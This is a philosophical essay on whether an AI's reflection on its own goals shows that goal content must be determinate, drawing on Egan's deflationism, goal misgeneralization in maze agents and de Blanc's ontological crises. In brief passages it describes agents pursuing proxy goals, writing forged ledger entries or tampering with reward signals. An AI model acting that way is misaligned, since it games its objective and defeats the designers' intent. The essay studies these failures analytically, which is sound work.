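# Does an AI's reflection on its own goals show that goal content must be determinate?

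## What goal content is, and what it means to deny that it is determinate

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error develops something internal that steers its behavior, which researchers usually call a goal. The content of a goal is what the goal is about, and so what would count as achieving it. A goal of fetching cheese and a goal of reaching the corner where cheese usually lies have different contents, even if both send an agent down the same path every day.

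Philosophers of mind disagree about what it means to attribute content to a state. Realists hold that a state has its content as a matter of fact, and that this fact helps explain what the agent does. Deflationists hold that when we talk about content, we are usefully describing a mechanism, not stating a further fact about it. Indeterminists hold that, at least in many cases, nothing settles which of several candidate contents is right. Most of this literature concerns animals and human speakers. It bears on AI because an agent that reasons about its own goal has to decide what the goal covers, which looks like a question about content.

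### Vehicle and content

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan starts from a distinction that all sides accept, between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content. The content is how the state represents things as being, and it sets the condition under which the state is accurate. If a representation causes anything, it does so through its vehicle.

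Her example is a machine that adds. Two of its physical states together cause a third, and under a suitable mapping the first two stand for 2 and 3 and the third for 5. Only the physical states, not the numbers, cause what the machine does. A mapping that doubled every number would fit the machine equally well, since 4 and 6 make 10.

A belief's accuracy condition is truth, while a desire or goal has a condition that the world may or may not satisfy. In an AI agent, the vehicle of a goal might be a pattern of activity in a neural network or a sentence the agent keeps in its notes. The content is what would have to happen for the agent to succeed, and the referent is the thing in the world that the content picks out, such as cheese or a corner.

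Content also makes error possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The person is mistaken because their inner state means *cat* and the paper isn't a cat. If the state had meant only *cat-like shape*, it would have been correct, even with the same cause.

### The frog

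The standard test case is a frog catching prey. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from fibers in the frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. Some fibers fired when a small object, three degrees across or less, passed through their part of the visual field, but not when the straight edge of a large dark object did. The frog's behavior is just as selective. It will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one, including a scrap of meat on a string.

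In a pond, flies, frog food and small dark moving things mostly occur together, and the frog's inner state correlates with all three. The state could represent any of them, and these readings differ on what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at the dangled meat, it has made a mistake if the state means *fly* but not if it means *frog food*. When it snaps at a moving bead, it has made a mistake on both of those readings, but not if the state means *small dark moving thing*.

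All of these readings predict the same snap. They differ on which snaps were errors, so a complete record of everything the frog ever snapped at would not show which reading is correct.

One way to choose between the candidate contents is to look at evolutionary history. Teleological theories of content hold that what a state represents depends on its biological function, roughly what natural selection favored it for. But the frog's detector helped the frog's ancestors by responding to small dark moving things and thereby getting them fed, and both facts help explain why the detector spread. The philosopher Karen Neander thinks the history still gives an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that selection can only have favored sensitivities that ancestral frogs had, and no frog's visual system was ever sensitive to nutritional value. On her view, the visual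 state therefore represents something small, dark and moving.

Egan concludes instead that "explanatory focus resolves indeterminacy." A theorist explaining the frog's role in its environmental niche will give its visual state the content *fly*. One explaining how the visual mechanism works may prefer *small dark moving thing*, and one interested in how the snap helps the frog survive may prefer *frog food*. Choosing *fly* still leaves rivals such as *undetached fly part*, since a detector of undetached fly parts would have fed the frog just as well. Egan answers that scientists write in ordinary language, which already sorts the world into things like flies. On her account, the theorist chooses the content, and the choice changes nothing in the frog.

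### No fact, or a fact nobody knows yet

Content is indeterminate when no fact settles what the state represents. In a case like this, indeterminacy is easy to confuse with underdetermination, which means only that the evidence at hand does not settle what the state represents, whether or not there is a fact that does.

An agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct illustrates underdetermination. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses this example to show that perfect training labels do not fix what the agent learns. It may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These labels match on the training code, so both policies are optimal. They differ on adversarial code, which is written so that the engineer gets it wrong. The training record alone does not show which policy the agent has, but the agent does have some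 disposition, and testing it on adversarial code would reveal which.

The classic example of indeterminacy comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes it in detail. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs by and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other things and noting whether the speaker agrees. A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". Every occasion that supports the first translation also supports the second, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine thinks that facts about meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave, and that these facts fit both translations. On his view, there is no further fact about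 which translation is right that a better test could reveal.

*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* defines the contrast more exactly, for two accounts that contradict each other but both fit all possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. For Quine, rival theories in natural science are underdetermined, even where no observation could ever separate them, while rival accounts of what a language's predicates denote are indeterminate. He can grant that there is a fact about whether "gavagai" denotes rabbits, since it would not have denoted them if there had been no speakers. He denies only that any fact favors one account of the whole language over an equally good rival.

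The distinction affects how much the frog example can show. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's 2025 book, objects that our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not imply that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues merely from the fact that theorists disagree, but it has less force against someone who thinks they would still disagree even if they knew everything about the frog's wiring and ancestry. Neander denies that they would, so the frog is a contested example of indeterminacy.

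### What deflationism denies

Deflationism allows that there are mental representations. In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan denies that a state is about something because it stands in a special, substantive relation to that thing. She also denies that content is essential to a state, since the same kind of state could have had different content or none. She holds that people always attribute content for a purpose, as a "gloss", or informal characterization. The vehicles are still real, and so are the causal processes that operate on them and the reliable correlations between inner states and the creature's normal surroundings. A theorist can still call a frog's snap at a bead a mistake, relative to the gloss she has chosen. On Egan's view, the describer's purposes make content determinate enough to use, but no fact about the frog's content holds regardless of anyone's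 purposes.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Some goals are written down. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the designer writes a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each step the agent can take from one state to another. Anyone can compute the reward for a step the formula covers. If people doubt whether the formula captures what the designer wanted, they can ask her.

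No one writes down a learned goal. Training adjusts the agent until its behavior scores well on a written objective, and whatever inside the agent produces that behavior is its goal, if anything is. The objective shapes that internal state but does not define what the state means.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that searches mazes and is rewarded for reaching cheese. In training the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so going to the corner scores nearly as well as going to the cheese. Suppose the two goals can require different behavior in a share α of the training mazes, and training may stop once the mouse's average score is within ε of the best possible. If scores run from 0 to 1, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average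 loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop with a mouse that ignores the cheese.

Suppose that mouse is then put into a set of mazes where the two goals conflict with frequency β, and where pursuing the wrong one can lose more than C each time. The paper proves that a policy can pass training, pursue the corner perfectly in the new mazes, and still fall more than βC short on cheese. The proof does not establish how often training finds such a policy. The proposed remedy is an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse does worst compared with an ideal player. This moves the cheese out of the corner until a mouse that ignores it no longer does well in training. The remedy works only for ambiguities that some available maze can expose, and only if the reward is reliable in that maze.

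Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that such a policy behaves "as if" in pursuit of the corner. A deflationist can accept the whole proof, because it concerns what policies do. A deflationist can also accept the results of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to seek one object, or two different objects in succession, and tests how well their training history and their behavior in familiar environments predict what they will do in unfamiliar ones. One can answer that question entirely in terms of dispositions, meaning what a system would do in given circumstances because of how it is built.

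### An agent that asks what its goal covers

Neither a frog nor a simple regulator considers what its goal is about. The Watt governor, for example, controls the speed of a steam engine. When the engine runs faster, a pair of spinning arms rises and closes a valve, which slows the engine. Philosophers have argued over whether the angle of the arms represents the speed. A thermostat is a similar device. If someone holds a warm lamp to its sensor in a freezing room, it switches the heating off without considering whether a warm sensor in a cold room counts as a warm room.

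Suppose instead that the mouse in the maze could represent its own goal, in a sentence such as "get the cheese" or some inner equivalent. In a new maze it finds a block made from cashew nuts, which no training maze contained. It can ask whether the block is cheese in the sense that matters and reach a verdict, which means treating the block as satisfying the goal or not. It might also learn some chemistry and start to model the maze in terms of fats and proteins. Its ontology, the set of kinds of thing it uses to model the world, would then no longer contain cheese as a basic item, and the mouse would have to work out what in the new model it was supposed to fetch.

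In reflective goal extension, an agent reasons about its own goal to work out what that goal requires in cases or in an ontology it was not trained on. An agent that can do this may also be able to change the goal based on what it concludes, by rewriting the sentence or by altering whatever in itself the sentence describes. But being able to examine a goal does not guarantee being able to change it, just as a person can decide that a fear is groundless and still feel it.

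How a theorist interprets the frog doesn't change what the frog does, but how the mouse interprets "cheese" determines whether it stops at the cashew block or keeps searching. Two mice with identical training records might choose different interpretations. If they do, an observer can't predict where each will end up from a description that merely fits the training record. Realists and deflationists disagree about whether the ability to reflect makes content matter in a way it did not before. A realist will be inclined to say it does, because the mouse is trying to get right what "cheese" refers to in its goal. A deflationist will answer that the mouse's reasoning is one more mechanism, and that anyone who knows the mouse's dispositions can predict where it stops without settling what the word refers to.

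## The argument from reflection, step by step

Two mice with the same training record can disagree about whether a cashew block is cheese, and then they end up in different places. The argument from reflection starts from cases like this and ends with a claim about content:

1. Several different contents fit everything the agent did in training.
2. An agent that reflects on its goal will meet cases, or adopt an ontology, in which those contents give different verdicts.
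3. What the agent does then depends on how its goal extends to the new cases.
4. A gloss that a describer chose because it fits the training behavior does not settle how the goal extends.
5. So that gloss cannot predict what the agent will do.
6. So the content of the goal, or the lack of any determinate content, affects outcomes.

No single text states all six steps. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig comes closest in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He argues that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, and that nobody can foresee what understanding of the world a learning agent will reach. It follows that nobody can foresee what the agent will take its goal to require. But he is arguing against people who expect a rational agent to keep its final goal forever, and he does not ask whether content is only a gloss. He leaves out only the most doubtful step, the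 move from failed prediction to a conclusion about content (step 6).

### An invented example: the diamond collector

Suppose a jeweler trains a robot to collect diamonds. She shows it 1,000 stones, of which 600 are mined diamonds and 400 are glass or quartz, and rewards it for keeping the diamonds. An assessor checks each stone with a thermal tester, a probe that measures how fast the stone draws heat away, and keeps a ledger of the stones that pass. By the end of training, the robot sorts all 1,000 correctly.

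At least three goals fit this record. The robot might be seeking carbon in a diamond lattice, stones that pass the tester, or stones with an entry in the ledger. The same 600 stones satisfy all three descriptions and the other 400 satisfy none.

Now the robot meets three new stones. The first is a lab-grown diamond, which the assessor leaves out of the ledger because he records only mined stones. The second is a moissanite, a crystal of silicon carbide that conducts heat well enough to register as diamond on the tester, so the assessor enters it by mistake. The third is a piece of glass with a forged entry in the ledger.

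| New stone | Goal: carbon in a diamond lattice | Goal: passes the thermal tester | Goal: has an entry in the ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab-grown diamond | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| Moissanite that fools the tester | Reject | Keep | Keep |
| Glass with a forged entry | Reject | Reject | Keep |

No two columns have the same verdicts. Three yes-or-no cases allow eight patterns of verdicts, and a robot with any of the eight could have scored perfectly in training. Training on another thousand stones of the same kinds would not rule out any of them. The differences also grow with the robot's abilities. A robot that wants the lattice might end up running a press that grows diamonds, while one that wants ledger entries only needs to write them.

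A simple sorting machine would face the same ambiguity without reflecting on anything, just as the frog does when someone dangles meat in front of it. Reflection adds a new way to reach the verdict. Suppose the robot keeps the sentence "collect diamonds" in its notes and can reason about it. It learns from a chemistry text that moissanite contains silicon. It might ask what the training stones had in common, and find at least three answers. It might also ask what the jeweler wanted, and decide that she wanted stones her customers would pay for, which is a fourth candidate. Anything the robot believes can now affect the verdict, and the robot may rewrite the sentence to fit its conclusions. Someone who wrote down "it wants diamonds" at the end of training can't tell from that phrase what the verdict will be.

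### Where each premise could fail

It is hard to deny that several contents fit the training behavior. The philosopher Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) shows that even a mundane goal has many candidate contents, using the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. It is unclear whether staples count as paperclips, or clips in a simulated world, or clips 20 nanometers long, which could never hold anything a person would call paper. Showing the machine a sample and asking for "things like this" doesn't help, because another object can resemble the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

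The premise looks weaker if the describer can use evidence beyond behavior. An engineer who opened up the robot and found that all its verdicts depended on a detector for ink on ledger pages would have good reason to drop the lattice reading. But Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, doubts that inspection will usually settle what a machine values. He holds that a machine's state is typically not enough to determine the content of its values, even though that content matters when people try to give an AI values like their own.

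The next premise, that a reflective agent will meet cases where the candidates diverge, fails for agents that face only familiar situations. Totschnig's example is a self-driving car whose model of the world covers only road traffic and doesn't change while it operates, so its understanding of its goal needn't change either. An agent could also hand the hard cases back to people, as the robot would if it took the moissanite to the jeweler. But Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, points out that identifying those people can raise a similar problem. If the agent's instructions describe its programmers in terms of an old ontology, it may not know how to find them in the new one.

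The premise that behavior depends on how the goal extends has two readings, and I think most of the trouble lies here.

"How the goal extends" could mean the process by which the agent works out its verdicts. The premise is then nearly trivial, and it fails only if habit or a competing drive overrides the reasoning. The phrase could also mean what the goal's content covers, whether or not the agent gets it right. The premise could then easily be false, since a robot whose goal covers only carbon lattices might still keep a moissanite by mistake.

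Steps 1 to 5 need only the reading about process, but step 6 needs the reading about content. The conclusion therefore depends on showing that content guides the process. Work on new cases by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever bears on whether it does.

The remaining premise is about the gloss. If several contents fit the training behavior, fitting that behavior doesn't select one of them. But a deflationist can require more of a gloss than that it fit the training behavior. Egan's theorist chooses a gloss for a purpose, and if her purpose is to predict what the robot will do with moissanite, she can study the robot's mechanism and choose a better gloss.

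Both sides can use Arbital's example of an agent that wants to make diamond and discovers nuclear physics. The agent has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. According to Arbital, we can't guess what considerations the agent would weigh without knowing more about it. That supports the premise, but "more about it" might just mean more about its mechanism. A commenter on the page argues that whatever process first taught an agent a concept could also carry the concept over to a new physical theory. If so, an observer who understood that process might predict the agent's decision.

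### Moving a goal into a new ontology

A new theory of physics challenges an agent's goals more than a new stone does. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it no longer has an obvious way to evaluate a state of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

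A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may tamper with the signal. He instead proposes a way to translate the goal.

In his setup, an ontology is a finite list of states the world could be in. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to every state in the old ontology. The agent now believes a new ontology, and U assigns no numbers to the new states.

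The procedure looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, along with a map ψ that goes the other way. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To test a pair, start in a new state, translate it into the old ontology with φ, take an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for the same action. The test also runs in the opposite direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. Writing 0 for the old ontology and 1 for the new, the procedure makes this total as small as it can:

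Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the sum, over the columns of the matrices, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Once the agent has φ, it composes the map with its old utility function, so the utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by the probabilities that φ gives.

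In de Blanc's example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four locations in a row, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search for the best maps and got the following φ, which gives the utilities in the last column.

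| New location | Old location 1 | Old location 2 | Old location 3 | Old location 4 | New utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should. He mentions a rival answer that he finds far-fetched, which is that the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected. This answer arises for the same reason as the collector's problem. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, but in the new corridor they aren't. The map favors the right end because new location 5 behaves like old location 4, in that the agent sees the same thing in both and moving right leaves it where it is.

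A different goal would have translated less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3, the same map would give new location 4 a utility of 1 and new location 3 a utility of 0.496. The procedure gives the agent a number to act on, but it doesn't determine whether the middle of the new corridor is really old location 2 or old location 3.

De Blanc calls the procedure ad hoc, and it applies only to finite models small enough to search. His search found several local optima (maps that no small change would improve), and he reports the best result from ten runs. An agent that settled on a different optimum might translate its goal differently. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objects that de Blanc never explains why he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value changes when the two distributions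 are swapped. Another thinks any search for an algorithm is premature while the philosophical problems remain open.

De Blanc also stipulates that only the structure of the two models should matter, not the labels on their states. A deflationist will like this, since the agent finds its new goal by searching over matrices, without consulting any fact about what the old goal referred to. But de Blanc checks the result against intuitions about what the agent ought to do, and a realist can ask what those intuitions are about if there is no fact about which translation is correct.

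### Goals that better physics leaves undefined

De Blanc's procedure always produces a utility, because φ has to send every new state to some mixture of old ones. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), worries about goals for which no translation makes sense. He imagines programming an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks that any goal we state in terms of our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could turn out to be undefined in the same way.

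He makes an exception for goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He thinks these would stay well-defined as an AI became more intelligent, but he sees no reason to expect that pursuing them would leave humans alive. Totschnig rejects the exception because physical terms also depend on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. The technical definition of a meter, for example, relies on the terms "light," "vacuum" and "second," which rely on such theories. Totschnig asks what we would do today with an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. We could read it as the people who wrote it did, but then nobody could carry it out. We could also read it as they would have if they had known modern chemistry, but then we would have to work out what they would have wanted.

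Tegmark's example conflates two ways a goal can fail. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses "warrantless goals," such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. It's clear what would satisfy that goal, but nothing does. The goal about souls may be like this. If there are no souls, the number that reach heaven is zero whatever the AI does, so the goal is well-defined but gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another. By contrast, a goal's content is indeterminate when an old concept splits into several new ones and no fact makes one a better replacement than the others.

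Even when a goal clearly has no referent, we can't predict from that alone what the agent will do. It might stop, or it might adopt a substitute goal. Arbital describes a stranger possibility, in which an agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms and wants carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If it saw evidence of nuclear physics, it would conclude that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms was simulating nuclear physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to make diamond in the world outside the computer. Its behavior depends on which hypotheses its designers allowed it to consider.

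### Three conclusions of different strength

The weak conclusion is that outcomes depend on something beyond the goal description that fits the training behavior. The collector example establishes this, provided that agents do meet cases where the candidate goals diverge. A deflationist can accept this conclusion without changing their position, because that something may be the mechanism.

The disjunctive conclusion is that outcomes depend on whether the goal has a determinate referent or lacks one. Its attraction is that it doesn't assume the robot's word "diamond" picks out anything in particular. But one or the other is true of every goal, so the disjunction alone is true of any agent. To make it informative, its defender has to show that having a referent leads to different behavior from lacking one. Suppose two collectors have the same circuitry and receive the same inputs, and so give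 the same verdict on the moissanite. Even if "diamond" refers determinately for only one of them, they keep the same stones. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the question of whether reference can differ while dispositions stay the same central to the philosophy of language.

The strong conclusion is that the content of the goal must be determinate. Totschnig reports that Bostrom and other writers on the risks of AI argue for something close to this. They hold that a rational agent needs a well-defined final goal, because a system without one would either do nothing or act arbitrarily. Totschnig answers that no goal is completely well-defined, since every goal leaves some room for interpretation. The corridor agent example supports this answer. If the agent values the middle location at 0.496, it can compare that location with the others and plan, even though nothing has settled which old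 location the middle one is. The agent needs a definite ranking of its options to act, but the vehicle can have a definite ranking even when the content is not determinate.

"Must be determinate" could also mean either that the agent needs determinate content to reflect at all, or that we need it to predict the agent. Petersen's 2016 paper describes a puzzle about reflection that he traces to David Hume. An agent that revises its final goal for a reason seems to be using some further standard, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, which the agent reaches by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they support one another. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. If he is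 right, an agent can reason its way to a more specific goal even if there was no fact at the outset about which specific goal was correct. Coherence may not single out one goal, since a collector that keeps lab-grown diamonds and one that rejects them could both have coherent goals.

Someone could predict the robot's behavior without any opinion about what "diamond" refers to, by showing a moissanite to an exact copy of the robot and watching what the copy does. Conversely, the robot's goal could be fully determinate and its behavior still unpredictable, because nobody knows what it will come to believe about chemistry. The argument's premises about the gloss concern what an observer can predict from the training record, so they don't support the claim that an agent needs determinate content in order to reflect.

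## The deflationist case: the mechanism predicts, and content only describes it

To resist the argument from reflection, a deflationist has to explain how anyone could predict what the diamond collector will do with a moissanite without first settling what its word "diamond" refers to. A deflationist can build an answer from Egan's account of which parts of an explanation let a theorist predict what a system will do and which only help people follow the explanation. Egan writes mainly about vision and movement, not about robots that reason about their goals.

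Egan's first claim in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* is that no substantive relation makes a state about something. She reached this view by examining the relations that philosophers have proposed. On a causal theory, a state means *cat* because cats cause it. Egan thinks such theories typically fail to rule out other causes as its meaning, such as the cat-like patterns on the retina that come between the cat and the state. If a state instead represents whatever it resembles in structure, as a map resembles a town, it represents too much, because any set of inner states resembles many things in structure.

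The facts about a system still limit what content a theorist may assign to its inner states, and she chooses among the remaining options according to her purpose. Egan considers an interpretation on which a system's states stand for the Dow Jones stock index. That interpretation would be justified only if the states tracked the market, and barring a miracle they could do so only through some causal connection with prices.

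### The theory and the gloss

The adding machine, whose states can stand for 2, 3 and 5 or equally well for 4, 6 and 10, shows how Egan divides an explanation into parts. She describes the machine with two functions. A realization function sorts its physical states into types. In an electrical adder, for instance, any voltage between 1.9 and 2.1 might count as the same type. These types are the vehicles. An interpretation function, which we can call *i*, then assigns a number to each type. The machine adds if, whenever vehicles s₁ and s₂ together cause s₃,

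i(s₃) = i(s₁) + i(s₂)

Someone who knows arithmetic can use the interpretation function to predict the machine's next state. If she knows which states stand for 7 and 9, she knows that they will cause the state that stands for 16.

Egan calls the numbers "mathematical content." She calls content in the usual sense, such as *edge* or *cup*, "cognitive content." Only cognitive content belongs to the gloss, and everything else belongs to what she calls the theory proper. Her main example is a filter that the vision scientist David Marr described, which smooths the image on the retina and measures how sharply the light changes from point to point.

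| Part of the explanation | In the case of Marr's filter | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function computed | A smoothing function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian | Theory proper |
| Algorithm and structures | The steps that compute the function, and the states they operate on | Theory proper |
| Physical realization | The neural tissue that carries out the steps | Theory proper |
| Ecological component | In our surroundings, sharp changes in light usually occur at the boundaries of objects | Theory proper |
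| Cognitive content | "This state represents an edge" | Gloss |

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in an ear, in a brain kept alive in a vat, or on a planet where light behaved differently, but would help a creature see in only some of these settings. A theorist therefore needs the ecological component, the facts about the normal environment, to explain why computing this function amounts to seeing. The word "edge" is optional, but it connects the mathematics to the ability she set out to explain. It also lets her describe the filter's response to a shadow in dim light as a mistake, even though the filter has computed its usual function correctly.

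Egan writes that the parts of the theory that don't mention the environment let a theorist predict and explain what the device will do anywhere, even in places where it fails at its usual task. A deflationist needs this claim to answer the argument from reflection, which depends on what happens when an agent leaves familiar surroundings.

Some philosophers, such as Fred Dretske, have wanted a theory to explain how content itself affects behavior, or how it "gets its hands on the steering wheel." Egan thinks this demand reverses the order of explanation, and that content looks causally relevant because theorists choose it to highlight part of the causal story, such as what usually causes a state or what the state leads to.

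### A vending machine moves to Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Daniel Dennett deflates content in a different way. He imagines a "two-bitser," an American drinks machine that enters a state called Q when it accepts a quarter. Certain slugs also put it into Q, and in the United States those acceptances are mistakes.

Someone then ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboa, a Panamanian coin, has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a quarter because American mints struck it from the same stock, so the machine accepts it. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the American quarter is a slug. The machine responds to every coin as it did before, but different responses now count as errors.

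Dennett asks what state Q means the first time the machine accepts a quarter-balboa. He thinks it depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first acceptance is already correct. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people rely on the machine. Nothing inside the machine distinguishes the two cases. Many of Dennett's opponents would agree about vending machines, whose states they think have meaning only because people give it to them. Dennett holds that the same goes for people, and that there is no deeper fact about what someone's thought means than about what state Q means.

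Egan agrees that no such fact fixes a single content, but she denies that her view is interpretivism, the position usually associated with Dennett. Roughly, an interpretivist holds that a system has a belief if attributing the belief makes good sense of its behavior, whatever its insides are like. Egan is a realist about vehicles. She holds that inner structures have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them, and that a theory that posits representations is committed to finding such structures. In the two-bitser, she can point to the part that tests coins. The same description of that part applies in Panama and the United States, and it mentions neither currency.

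### Reflection as part of the mechanism

The two-bitser never considers which coins it is for. Suppose it could read its lease, learn that a Panamanian franchise now owns it, and switch on a camera to reject coins with an American design. How it interpreted its job would then affect which coins it kept, which is the situation the argument from reflection describes. The deflationist answers that reading a lease and switching on a camera are also processes inside the machine, so a description of the mechanism that left them out would be incomplete.

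The same goes for the diamond collector. Suppose that its verdict on a new stone depends on the sentence in its notes, g, on its other beliefs, b, and on what its sensors record about the stone, x. Then some function V gives

verdict = V(g, b, x)

and reflection is one of the steps that compute V. Imagine a simple version. The robot lists the rules that fit its 1,000 training stones, looks up "diamond" in whatever reference book it has, and adopts the rule closest to the definition there. With a chemistry text that defines diamond as carbon in a certain lattice, it rejects the moissanite. With a dealer's handbook that defines diamond as any stone that passes the thermal tester, it keeps it. An observer who knows the routine and the book can predict the verdict either way. She doesn't have to decide whether "diamond" referred to the lattice all along.

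Rewriting the goal adds a second function. If the robot replaces its sentence after each stone, then some function W gives

next sentence = W(g, b, x)

and the observer can follow the changes by applying W repeatedly. After twenty stones the sentence may look nothing like "collect diamonds." That would surprise anyone who relied on the original phrase, but not someone who knew W.

On this reading, most of the argument from reflection is correct, since the phrase "it wants diamonds" doesn't settle the verdict on the moissanite. But Egan lets theorists use a content as a placeholder before they have worked out the mechanism, and replace it when they know more. The phrase's failure shows that a description of training behavior leaves out part of the mechanism, but not that the missing part is a fact about reference.

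The argument does succeed against a deflationist who holds that an agent's goal is whatever description best summarizes its observed behavior so far, and that there is nothing more to find out. Many descriptions summarize the collector's training equally well but have different implications for the moissanite, so this view gives no basis for a prediction and no reason to think anything is missing. Dennett need not hold this view, since he grants that someone who knew enough about the two-bitser's physics and design could predict at least some of the slugs that would fool it. Quine need not hold it either, since he counts everything that speakers are disposed to do, including in situations that never arise.

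Egan's account leaves a practical problem. She thinks a computational theory is useful partly because it assigns a mechanism to a class of functions people already understand. In her other main example, Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, the brain finds the direction of a reach by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. This is vector subtraction, which a mariner could also use to plot a course to buried treasure. No comparably familiar function describes how a reasoning agent decides what its goal covers, and naming the function "V" doesn't tell anyone how to compute it.

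Until someone finds such a function, people will predict a reasoning agent much as they predict each other, by attributing beliefs and goals. Egan treats these attributions as a kind of measurement. Orlandi reports that Egan compares saying that someone believes it is raining to saying that an object is at 20°C. The number locates the object's temperature on a scale, though the object has no numerical property, and the sentence about rain likewise picks out a set of causes in the person. Orlandi replies that a realist will want to know why this sentence picks out the set that leads to rain-related behavior rather than, say, the one that leads to uncontrollable laughter. The realist explains this by saying that the person really is related to a representation of the fact that it is raining. A deflationist could answer that people have long adjusted their use of such sentences to fit one another's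 behavior, much as they have calibrated thermometers. That explains why the sentences work in ordinary cases, but it gives less reason to trust them for a machine that extends its goals in unfamiliar ways.

Predictive success doesn't show that content is unreal. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, argues that scientists consider only causal relations from the start, so they haven't discovered that meaning doesn't exist just because they don't mention it. Egan replies, in the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, that her own account does justice to both the scientific and the everyday picture, and that nobody has to choose between them. A deflationist can concede Chirimuuta's point, because blocking the argument from reflection requires only the claim that the mechanism and its inputs suffice for the outcome.

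### Does the mechanism have a determinate description?

If everyday content is indeterminate, the numbers that Egan puts in its place may be indeterminate too, as Facchin objects in *Troubles with mathematical contents*. Facchin points out that the states of a machine that adds pairs of numbers from 1 to 9 could equally well stand for American presidents in order of office. One theorist could say the machine adds 7 and 9 to get 16, and another could say it maps Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln.

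In his other example, which doesn't require such an odd interpretation, a device takes two symbols, each either @ or #, and produces @ only when both are @.

| Inputs | Output | If @ means "true" | If @ means "false" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| @, @ | @ | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| @, # | # | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| #, @ | # | false and true: false | true or false: true |
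| #, # | # | false and false: false | true or true: true |

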